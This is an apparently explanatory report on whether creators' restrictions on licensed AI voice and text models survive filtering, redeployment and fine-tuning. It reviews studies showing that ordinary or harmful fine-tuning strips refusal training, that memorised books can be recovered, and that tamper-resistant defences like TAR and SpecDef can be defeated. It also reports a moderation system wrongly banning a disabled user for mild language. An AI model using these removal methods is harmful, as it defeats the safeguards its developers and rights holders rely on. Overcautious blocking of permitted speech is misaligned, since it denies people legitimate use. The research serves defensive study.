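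ElevenLabs sets the categories. The narrator could turn Live Moderation on, but the addendum doesn't list the categories, so she couldn't tell from it whether political advertising is covered. The addendum also mentions no way for the owner of a voice to add words or topics, such as her list of slurs. The description mentions only a check on the requested text, while her rule is about what a listener can hear. ElevenLabs may run other checks on the audio, but she would need the company to confirm that.

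A change to the moderation setting applies only to users who add the voice afterwards. If the narrator shares her voice without moderation and 400 customers add it before she turns moderation on, those 400 can keep using the voice unmoderated. She should therefore turn moderation on before sharing the voice. If she forgets, she would probably have to remove the voice, wait until existing users lose access, and share it again.

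ElevenLabs calls that wait the notice period. The owner chooses its length when she first shares the voice. If she picks 30 days and removes the voice on March 1, no new users can add it from that day, but people who already have it can keep generating speech until March 31. They can still use those recordings afterwards. ElevenLabs may pay more for a longer notice period, and the owner can lengthen it later but not shorten it.

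A 30-day period would satisfy the narrator's rule that no one may make new audio more than 30 days after she withdraws. A longer period, accepted in return for better pay, would break that rule. The addendum's terms for old recordings suit her finished audiobooks but not political advertisements, because they make no exception for recordings that broke a restriction.

### How many mistakes to expect

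A filter can let a forbidden request through or block a legitimate one. Even a filter that is right more than 99 percent of the time can make thousands of mistakes in a large service.

In this example with invented numbers, a voice service receives 1,000,000 requests, and 0.2 percent of them are forbidden. Its filter catches 95 percent of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the others.

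| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate requests | 4,990 | 993,010 | 998,000 |
| All requests | 6,890 | 993,110 | 1,000,000 |

The filter lets 100 forbidden outputs through and blocks 4,990 legitimate requests. Almost three quarters of the requests it blocks are legitimate, because legitimate requests are so much more common that the small fraction it wrongly blocks outnumbers the forbidden requests it catches.

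The 100 failures amount to 1 in 10,000 requests, ten times the rate that the narrator's contract allows for ordinary use. To get down to 1 in 100,000, the filter would have to catch 99.5 percent of forbidden requests instead of 95 percent. The current filter would also meet the limit if only 0.02 percent of requests were forbidden, because it would then let through ten in a million. So a low violation rate in a service's logs may only mean that few people have tried to break the rule. Her contract therefore has a second limit of 1 failure in 1,000 requests designed to produce a slur. The filter would exceed that limit, since it would let through about 50 in 1,000 even if deliberate attempts were no harder to catch than other forbidden requests.

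The operator can usually catch more forbidden requests by lowering the classifier's threshold, but this also blocks more legitimate ones. If the filter caught 99 percent of forbidden requests but wrongly blocked 2 percent of the others, it would let through only 20 forbidden outputs, but the number of legitimate requests it blocked would rise to 19,960.

The audio check helps if it catches mistakes that the text check misses. If it caught 95 percent of the 100 remaining failures, only five would reach a listener. In practice, both checks miss some of the same failures, such as a slur that isn't on the word list.

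Human reviewers can correct some errors, but reviewing the 6,890 blocked requests at 30 seconds each would take about 57 hours. If the service received a million requests a day, it would need at least seven people working full-time on this one rule. The reviewers would restore legitimate requests but would not see any of the 100 forbidden outputs that the filter had passed unless the operator also had them check a sample of the delivered outputs.

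Companies are cautious about how well their filters work. OpenAI wrote of Sora's audio safeguards that "perfect protections are difficult", and ElevenLabs gives no guarantee. The incidents in Fortnite and on Sora show that filters fail, but not how often, because nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts were made for each published clip. An overall accuracy figure would not help the narrator much, because a filter can be very good at recognising violent threats and poor at recognising slurs in Portuguese. She should ask for both error rates on her own rule, measured separately on the kinds of script that customers submit and on deliberate attempts to break it.

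### When the filter blocks legitimate speech

Wrongful blocks can harm the contributor as well as the operator, by making her voice useless for the work she licensed it for. If the narrator's filter stops a chapter because a place name sounds like a listed word, the publisher may hire a different voice.

The harm is greater when the synthetic voice is the only one a person has. Joyce Esser has motor neuron disease, which gradually takes away control of the muscles used for speech. She used ElevenLabs to re-create her old voice from recordings and spoke by typing. She typed "Come on, Hunnie, get your arse in gear!!" and added a remark about putting her knickers on. The next day she received a warning about inappropriate language, and then ElevenLabs banned her. MIT Technology Review reported her case in an article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'*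 (2025).

ElevenLabs apologised and restored her account, but the reason for the ban remained unclear. Esser said that a human had banned her, so human review does not necessarily prevent this kind of mistake. The penalty was also disproportionate, because closing the account took away her voice, whereas refusing one sentence would only have been annoying.

Esser was both the contributor and the user, and she needed nobody else's consent for what she said. A rule that protects the narrator from strangers makes little sense when a person is speaking through her own replica. An operator can allow for this by applying different rules to different voices and users. It can also refuse a single request before considering suspension, tell the user which rule applied, and offer a quick appeal. The account should stay open during the appeal if the user depends on the voice to talk.

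### When the model changes or leaves the server

A filter can survive fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, not the filter. Suppose the operator trains the narrator's replica on livelier dialogue and this weakens its trained-in refusal to say slurs. The filter can still block the slur, because its word list is in a separate file and any classifier it uses has its own weights. The same is true if the operator quantises the model or replaces it with a new one.

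Instructions are an exception. They also stay on the server, but they work only if the model follows them, and a fine-tuned model may do so less reliably.

An update can still break a filter indirectly. If the service looks up the narrator's rules by the name of her voice, a derivative model under a new name may have no rules attached. A speech-recognition program that transcribes calm narration well may also make more mistakes if the updated voice shouts. The operator should copy the rules to every derivative and repeat the tests after each change to the model.

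A filter can survive redeployment if the model stays on its host's servers. Many companies build products on a voice that another company hosts. Their software sends text to the host and receives audio back, so every request still passes through the host's filter. A filter that a game studio adds to its own game covers only that game. The narrator should therefore ask that the company hosting her voice enforce her rules, so that they cover all its customers.

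The weights file doesn't contain the word list or classifier that a hosted service uses to block forbidden output, so this protection ends when someone runs the weights on another computer.

The copy can then produce everything the filter was blocking. If the language model memorised a chapter of the novelist's book, the filter kept the chapter from users but left it in the weights. Years of output from the hosted service without the chapter would not show that it was gone from the weights.

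## What fine-tuning does to restrictions trained into a model

When someone runs a model without its host's filter, the only technical restrictions left are the ones in its weights. Developers usually put them there through refusal training, in which they show the model forbidden requests paired with refusals or reward it for refusing such requests. Fine-tuning often weakens these refusals, even when the data is harmless.

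### What refusal training changes

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It scores every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one. For a given request, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

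Suppose a user asks for the opening chapter of the novelist's best-known book, which the model has memorised. Before refusal training, the model might produce the chapter's first word with a probability of 0.9, and each later word might also be very likely given the words before it. Refusal training could cut the first probability to 0.001 by making "I cannot" the usual opening. The whole chapter is then 900 times less likely, even if the later probabilities stay the same. If the user supplies the first sentence, the model can still continue from there.

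*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in versions of two small open-weight models, Llama 2 and Gemma, tested on 330 harmful requests. With refusal training, Llama 2 began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Without refusal training, it gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so refusal training only needed to make the opening more likely.

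Conversely, models with refusal training went from almost never giving harmful answers to giving them more than half the time once the researchers supplied enough of a harmful answer's opening. Qi and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the versions with and without refusal training assigned to each token. The probabilities differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that.

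The training method helps explain this. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start and rarely write an answer that begins to help and then stops. When developers use rewards instead, the model soon opens nearly every answer to a request it should refuse with a refusal, so the training rarely corrects an answer that has started badly. Other methods can affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens as the standard method did.

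### The 2023 experiments

Fine-tuning can cheaply undo a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. The model then answered nearly any harmful request. They also fine-tuned on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, including Alpaca and Dolly. This weakened refusals too, though less, so a company that only wanted a more useful assistant could damage them without noticing.

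This can happen because of what fine-tuning optimises. It looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

−Σ log P(answer | request; θ + Δθ)

where the sum has one term for each example in the new dataset. If the dataset contains no forbidden requests, the sum is the same whether or not the model still refuses them. Nothing in the training protects the refusal.

Fine-tuning can also remove a restriction quickly, because the model doesn't have to learn anything new. If the model refuses a request with probability 0.98 and complies with probability 0.02, the refusal's score is higher by ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. Shifting the difference by 3.9 towards compliance makes the two equally likely, and shifting it by 6 cuts the probability of refusal to about 0.11. Qi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to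 22.4 percent after two weight updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

### How much ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Most people who fine-tune the narrator's or novelist's model will not want to break a restriction, so the effect of harmless data matters more to the risk of losing one by accident. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on up to five harmless datasets each, producing 138 fine-tuned models. They gave each one 288 harmful requests and had another AI model judge the answers. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

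The kind of data made a large difference. The table covers seven of the models. The researchers fine-tuned each one three times on each dataset using LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model.

| Fine-tuning data | Runs in which compliance rose by 10 points or more | Size of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | Median 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | Median 22 points |
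| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | Median 15 points |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3 of 21 | A few points at most, except in one model, where it was 23 to 35 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, originally complied with 0.7 percent of the harmful requests. After fine-tuning on any of the three instruction datasets, it complied with 34 to 59 percent. After fine-tuning on the maths or medical data, it complied with 0.3 to 1.4 percent, so it still refused almost all of them. Full fine-tuning on the instruction datasets raised compliance more than LoRA did, to between 53.5 and 84.4 percent.

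Repeating a run on the same data could also change the result. Three runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that sets the random choices made during training) varied in compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A game studio that fine-tunes a model safely once can't assume the next run on the same dialogue will be safe too.

Fine-tuning on maths data can also weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of refusals in Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, whereas Cao and colleagues found little change when they trained the same model on the same dataset. The training settings or the tests may explain the difference. A developer would have to measure the effect on its own model.

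Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, found an even wider range in three models that listen to speech and answer in text. One of them, Kimi-Audio, initially gave harmful answers to 4.6 percent of harmful spoken requests. Fine-tuning on random samples of harmless spoken questions changed this to 2.9, 5.4 or 32.7 percent, depending on sample size. The figure reached 87.1 percent when the researchers chose the harmless questions worded most like harmful ones. A developer could end up with such a selection by chance, since the researchers could not tell the chosen samples from random ones by inspecting them.

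Two measures prevented most of the damage to the model's refusals. Fine-tuning on the harmless recordings least similar to harmful requests preserved the refusals, and adding a written safety instruction when the model ran brought harmful answers close to zero. However, whoever runs a copy of the model can leave the instruction out.

Some developers fine-tune a model because it refuses too much. An audiobook publisher, for example, might train the narrator's replica to stop rejecting a place name that sounds like a slur. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies this kind of fine-tuning in language models. It pairs harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses with helpful answers, and examines when training on these pairs also makes the model comply with harmful requests. In the narrator's case, the replica could learn to accept the slur as well as the place name.

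### Whether the model forgets what is forbidden

In 2023 Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The model might forget its refusal training, or training it to be more helpful might work against refusing. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model no longer recognises a forbidden request or recognises it and answers anyway.

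Cao and colleagues separated the two with probes, simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a request. They trained the probes on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They took readings at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer begins, which is part of the formatting that marks the start of the model's turn.

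Probes at the end of the request worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. But just before the answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size in the models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87 percent in the others. Within each model, the requests it went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

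This is good evidence against forgetting, at least for general safety refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) takes a different approach and similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that turns recognition into refusal. Roh and colleagues also found that audio models keep the recognition but lose the refusal. They assert that text models lose both, but the results from the 138 text models contradict this.

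A probe shows only that information is present in a model. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change before the answer causes the loss of refusals. Their probes were less accurate on requests from new sources. On those requests, the reading taken at the end of the request kept a median of 84 percent of its separation in the weakened models. They didn't test whether a developer could use the surviving information to restore the refusal.

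### Why refusals drift back

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) describe mathematically how quickly a trained-in behaviour disappears. Their alignment score S is the probability that a model's answer meets a chosen condition, such as safety, a positive tone or, in principle, the absence of slurs.

In a simplified form, for a single token of an answer, the change in the score after a small amount of fine-tuning is proportional to

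p(1 − p) × [−pA + (1 − p)B + D]

Here p is the probability that the answer meets the condition. A measures how concentrated the model's acceptable answers are on a few tokens, and B measures the same for its unacceptable answers. Each is a sum of squared probabilities, so it equals 1 if the model always uses the same token and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. D is positive if the new training data resembles the acceptable answers more than the unacceptable ones, and negative if the reverse is true.

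Huang and colleagues call D the driving force and the other two terms together the rebound force. The rebound occurs because each training step lowers a token's score in proportion to its current probability, while raising the scores of tokens in the new data. If a model nearly always opens with the same refusal, most of its probability is on one token, so that token's score falls the most.

Suppose a model refuses forbidden requests 95 percent of the time and always opens its refusals the same way, while its unacceptable answers are spread evenly over ten openings. A is 1 and B is 0.1, so the rebound is −0.95 + 0.005, or about −0.95. If the refusals were also spread evenly over ten openings, the rebound would be only −0.09. When the fine-tuning data is unrelated to the restriction, D is close to zero, so the refusals weaken in both cases, but about ten times faster in the first.

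The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0475 when p is 0.95 and 0.25 when p is 0.5, so the loss should start slowly and speed up as p approaches 0.5. The 2024 experiment on Llama 2 fits this, since the biggest jump in harmful answers came between the second and fourth updates.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of concentration by training two small models to refuse, using four datasets that ranged from one fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful answers or on Alpaca. In both cases, the models trained on less varied refusals lost their refusal behavior faster. In a separate experiment, longer refusal training did not stop the models from rapidly returning to how they had behaved before it.

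When the researchers trained a model to refuse, undid that training and then repeated it, the model relearned refusal more easily than it had first learned it. It relearned faster when the first round had been longer. A studio that accidentally damages a restriction may therefore be able to restore it with a short final round of refusal training. Bad behaviour that a developer has trained away can also return after a few training steps, as unlearned material can.

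The theory covers supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with limited data, and the experiments used models of up to eight billion weights. The forces are too complex to measure directly in a language model, so the results agree with the theory but don't confirm its formula. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from other researchers that could also be true, including that safety training affects only a small share of the weights and that some harmless data resembles the data used in safety training.

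A contributor can still ask the developer to train her restriction with varied requests and varied refusals, because a single stock phrase is easy to produce but fine-tuning seems to remove it sooner.

### Recovering books from fine-tuned models

The refusals in these studies mostly concern dangerous requests, such as how to rob a bank. The closest test of a contributor's restriction is *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much three models could reproduce, after fine-tuning, of 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, and all three declined to produce long passages from copyrighted books when asked directly.

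The researchers trained the models to expand plot summaries into full passages, a task that a commercial writing assistant might perform. For 30 of the test books, the training data came from other books by the same author. For the other 51, none of which Haruki Murakami wrote, the training data came only from his novels. The researchers then gave the models summaries of passages from the test books and checked whether the answers matched the originals.

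Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of at least five consecutive words. The researchers generated 100 answers for each passage, compared every answer with the entire book, and marked each matching run. They removed matches that only repeated a phrase from the summary. For example, in a 1,000-word chapter, one answer might match words 101 to 112, another words 108 to 130, and a third words 500 to 505, but the third only because the summary contained that phrase. The first two matches overlap and together cover 30 words, and the third is excluded, so the chapter's coverage is 3 percent.

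Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36 percent coverage. It wrote passages that followed the plot in different words, and no matching run was longer than 26 words. The researchers measured this baseline only for GPT-4o because of the cost, though preliminary tests of the other two models gave similar results. After fine-tuning, average coverage across the three models was 35 percent for the books tested with the same author's work and 49 percent for those tested with Murakami's. GPT-4o reached 91.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, up from 7.9 percent. Its longest matching run, from *The Hunger Games*, was 467 words.

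Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave results similar to those from training on Murakami's novels. To see what kind of training data was needed, the researchers tried two other sources, testing each on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories, in the same format and number as the Murakami examples, raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs.

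Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restores a model's access to text from its original training, which almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories. Woolf's prose is also closer in style to other literary fiction, so this control can't fully separate the effect of earlier training from the effect of style. It does show that learning to expand summaries was not enough to make the model recall books. Recall therefore seems to need a particular kind of fine-tuning data, whereas fine-tuning on general instructions was often enough to weaken safety refusals.

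A comparison of three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows that instruction training suppressed most of the copying but left the text in the weights. Coverage reached 92.0 percent in the base model, which had no instruction training, and was between 10.5 and 24.5 percent in the instruction-tuned version, depending on the book. Fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised coverage again, to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. The distinction between suppressing text and removing it matters in copyright cases where courts weigh a developer's safeguards.

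Gemini sometimes returned an empty response with a notice that identified the book. Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to this output filter, which seems to have mainly cut long quotations. For *The Hunger Games*, Gemini covered more of the book than DeepSeek did (67 percent compared with 57 percent), but its longest verbatim run was 76 words, compared with 305 for DeepSeek. So Google's filter kept working after customers fine-tuned the model, as a separate program should, but it let through runs longer than the novelist's 50-word limit.

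### How much of this would break the novelist's rule

Coverage can be high even if a reader would not recognise any passage as copied. Runs of five to nine words made up 76.6 percent of the coverage in the Murakami experiment and 89.8 percent in the same-author experiment. Many runs that short are ordinary phrases. When Liu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' answers with unrelated books, average coverage was still 11.1 percent. GPT-4o's coverage before fine-tuning was lower, at 7.36 percent, so it may have included no memorised text.

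Fine-tuning raised coverage far above this floor, but some of the rise may come from the model writing sentences in a novelist's style about the right characters and events. The comparison with unrelated books doesn't account for this, because the scenes were different. Coverage can be high even when no long passage is copied. GPT-4o covered 47 percent of John Grisham's *The Client*, but the longest run was 20 words, which would not break the novelist's rule.

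Runs of more than 50 words made up only 5.6 percent of the coverage in the Murakami experiment and 1.7 percent in the other. That is roughly 3 percent and 0.6 percent of the text of an average book. But GPT-4o reproduced far more of some books in such runs, including 68.9 percent of *Coraline* and 43.6 percent of *The Hunger Games*. In a 90,000-word novel, 43.6 percent would be about 39,000 words, compared with the novelist's limit of 1,000.

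The longest run of consecutive words from each book tests her rule more directly. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o did not produce 50 consecutive words from any of the 81 books. Afterwards, it did so for 54 of them, and for 14 it exceeded the HarperCollins deal's limit of 200 consecutive words. These counts come from 100 attempts per passage and don't measure the share of answers that broke the rule, so they can't show whether a model would meet her limit of one violation in 1,000 attempts.

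Her risk depends partly on how well known her book is. Coverage tended to be higher for books with more ratings on the reader site Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly), probably because popular books appear more often in training data. A little-known novel may be safer, unless the developer trains on the licensed copy many times.

A refusal, or a clean test of the released model, does not prove that the novelist's text is gone. She can ask the developer to fine-tune a copy of the model on ordinary published fiction, and then count the long passages from her books that it reproduces word for word. If the developer lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, her contract should also require the output filter to stay on for their versions. OpenAI and Google both offered customer fine-tuning for the models in this study.

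The fine-tuned models also reproduced passages that the summaries had not described. Of the runs of more than 20 words that GPT-4o reproduced, 39.9 percent came from a different part of the book than the one summarized. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different summaries. A user writing about something similar could therefore receive a passage of the contributor's work without meaning to copy it.

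### What remains untested for the narrator

The results for books concern word-for-word recall, so they are weak evidence about whether a restriction on slurs in a particular voice would survive fine-tuning. The studies of refusals don't settle that either. Roh and colleagues come closest, but they scored only the text their models produced. None of these studies tested a cloned voice or a restriction that applies to only one person's voice.

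The explanation based on the first few tokens may not apply to the replica. A chatbot can refuse a request in its opening words, but a slur might come 3,000 words into a chapter the replica is otherwise supposed to read. The replica would have to skip or silence that word and then continue. A refusal in the middle of a reading could be more or less fragile than one at the start.

Later training could also affect the two halves of her restriction, her voice and the slurs, differently. If a studio fine-tunes the model on a historical drama in which other voices say slurs, the model learns to do what she prohibited, but in other voices. That might weaken its refusal to say slurs in her voice, even though none of the new recordings are hers. Fine-tuning on her own shouted dialogue, which contains no slurs, might change how the model represents her voice, and with it the refusal tied to that voice.

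The narrator can ask the company to test fine-tuning on both kinds of recording before it releases the weights. The company would fine-tune several copies of the replica on each kind, using different random seeds, and have every copy read the same scripts containing words from her list. It would then count the audible slurs and compare the number with that from the original replica to see how much of the refusal had survived.

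## Training a model to keep its restrictions

If such a test shows that fine-tuning weakens the narrator's refusal, the company can try tamper-resistant training before it releases the weights. This method aims to keep a restriction in place however other people train the model later.

The model also has to stay useful. Replacing every weight with a random number would stop the replica from saying slurs, but the replica could no longer read audiobooks.

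### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which rehearses later fine-tuning during training. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and repeats these steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps on data that someone might use to remove the restriction. This is the inner loop. The developer does this with several kinds of data.
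2. Measure how badly each fine-tuned copy breaks the restriction, and calculate which changes to its weights would make it comply.
3. Run the original model on ordinary text and calculate which changes would keep it useful.
4. Apply a small combined correction to the original model and discard the copies. This is one step of the outer loop.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_restrict(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

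attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. L_restrict is high when the fine-tuned copy breaks the restriction, and E averages it over the simulated attacks. L_retain is high when the model, before the simulated fine-tuning, predicts ordinary text badly or when its internal numbers on that text drift from those of the starting model. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. Ordinary refusal training would use L_restrict(θ), which measures violations before anyone has fine-tuned the model.

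It would take too much computation to work out exactly how changing the original weights would affect the copy 64 steps later. TAR instead calculates the correction for the copy and applies it to the original, as if fine-tuning had added a fixed amount to each weight.

The choice of L_restrict matters too. An earlier approach aimed to maximize the attacker's training error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps of fine-tuning, but the attacker then quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead trains the copy to spread probability widely over possible next tokens, so that it can only guess. This eventually worked throughout the simulated attack.

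The inner loop could fine-tune copies of the narrator's replica on other speakers' slurs and on her own shouted dialogue, and the outer loop would penalise any slur that a listener could hear in her voice. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method only on language models, so this would be a new use of it.

In its developers' tests, TAR was much better at suppressing knowledge than at preserving refusals. Llama 3 8B originally scored 70.5 percent on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25 percent. TAR reduced this to 28.1 percent. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the score after an attack averaged 35.2 percent, while models with other defences recovered to between 61 and 66 percent. TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

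When TAR was used to protect refusals, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model also scored 6.3 instead of 8.1 on a ten-point test of conversation. The narrator's restriction is closer to a refusal than the novelist's is, so TAR's better result is more relevant to the novelist's.

### Making fine-tuning damage the model

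Other methods try to make the whole model useless if someone removes its restrictions by fine-tuning. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes one such method. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes another, SpecDef, which makes any fine-tuning unstable.

A tiny model shows how SpecDef works. Suppose the model multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second, and both equal 1. Changing them to 1,000 and 0.001 leaves the output the same, because their product is still 1. But the output is now 1,000 times as sensitive to the second weight, and the correction that training calculates for that weight is also 1,000 times as large. One training step therefore moves the output about a million times as far as before, which badly overshoots. Much smaller steps would avoid this, but they would barely change the model's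 other weights.

With a large enough multiplier, SpecDef barely changed the scores of an eight-billion-weight language model, but fine-tuning then ruined the model within about ten steps. Rosati and colleagues also tested an image model that had lost the ability to imitate Van Gogh's style through deliberate erasure, which is close to what a living painter might ask for. The style came back within ten passes through the new training images with two earlier methods, but had not returned after 50 with SpecDef.

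SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. A game studio could run the narrator's replica but could not adapt it to battle dialogue, even though adapting it may be why the studio wanted the weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions might block only some kinds of training.

### Testing 21 models

These defences look promising in their developers' own experiments. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested several of them in the same way, by trying to break the refusals of 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had strengthened with different defences, including TAR.

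The researchers used nine kinds of modification. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, six were fine-tuning on harmful data in various forms, and one altered the model's internal numbers while it ran. For each combination of model and modification, an automated search ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers.

A trial counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search could pick models that agreed to every request but were no longer very useful. One model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59 to 18 percent when the researchers dropped the limit.

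Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied with the harmful request and how specific and convincing it was. Every model's worst-case score was above 0.74. The undefended Llama 3 8B reached 0.88, and TAR lowered this by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

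Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences, each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.1, yet harmful fine-tuning still brought those models' average harmfulness to at least 0.70. In smaller tests without defences, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to modify as models with eight billion, so size alone does not seem to protect a restriction.

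All these tests used general safety refusals in text, so they don't measure how often a model would break the narrator's restriction on slurs. But they show that a developer's claim to have made a refusal durable needs outside testing.

### Why outside testers find less resistance

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that developers often describe their defences as withstanding fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In outside tests, the best defences last only several hundred steps. Part of this gap comes from the difference in units, because a training step usually processes a batch of examples. In batches of 64, 10,000 examples take only about 156 steps.

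The rest comes largely from how hard the testers try. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful text into noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The re-test used the same model, data, code and settings, but shuffled the training examples. Qi and colleagues found that repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds was enough to make both defences fail. Small changes to the training settings or to the wording around each test question could also change the result.

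Rosati and colleagues found that a TAR model's resistance to fine-tuning depended on the size of each training update. They fine-tuned the model on hazardous biology and measured how many steps it took to answer 60 percent of the test questions correctly. With the smallest updates, its accuracy was still close to chance after 510 steps. With the four larger sizes, it reached 60 percent in an average of 66 to 126 steps.

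A defence can do well on average and still fail against someone who keeps trying, because a person who wants to use the narrator's voice for a forbidden purpose needs to succeed only once. If each attempt at removing a restriction had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 40 attempts would be 87 percent (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Tamirisa and colleagues reported an average over their attacks, while Hossain and colleagues reported the worst case.

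In at least one case, developers have narrowed their claims. TAR's developers originally claimed resistance to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, according to Qi and colleagues. In a later version of the TAR paper, which cites the re-test, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

Qi and colleagues compare a good claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The narrator could ask for a claim in the same form, such as "no more than 1 slur in 1,000 attempts after 500 steps of fine-tuning, in the worst of 40 trials with different settings". A restriction can fail partway through fine-tuning and a final test may miss it, so the testers should measure throughout, as a second test framework, *TamperTest*, does.

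### What theory rules out

With enough data and computing power, someone can fine-tune any restriction out of a model, because in the extreme case they can change every weight until little of the original is left. A defence can therefore only increase the data and computing power needed to remove a restriction, and recent theoretical work shows limits on how much some defences can increase them.

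Rosati and colleagues proved that someone who understands the defence can defeat a broad class of methods that work by slowing down training, including their own SpecDef. Making the model larger restores fast training, and the extra computation grows only in proportion to the added size. In one experiment with a small language model, undoing SpecDef required making the model four to ten times as large, depending on how strongly they had applied it. At the top of that range, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This would deter someone with little skill or equipment, but not a well-funded organisation.

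*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing all information about something from a model does not guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. In one example, a model outputs a × b × x, where x is always 1 or −1, and the forbidden ability is to output x itself. If a is 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about x.

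If b is 1, a single training step can change a from 0 to 1, which restores the ability. If b is also 0, ordinary training cannot start, because changing either weight alone has no effect, although someone could still nudge both weights first. The two versions behave identically and reveal equally little about x, so testing their outputs would not show that the first is far easier to retrain.

Real models can also have many sets of weights that produce the same outputs but respond differently to training. Rosati and colleagues tested a small language model that had unlearned a task and needed 280 training steps to relearn it. After they rewrote its weights in a form that produced the same outputs, the model relearned the task in 25 steps. This was a single comparison, but they found a similar effect in a model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had kept dangerous biology texts out of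 the training data.

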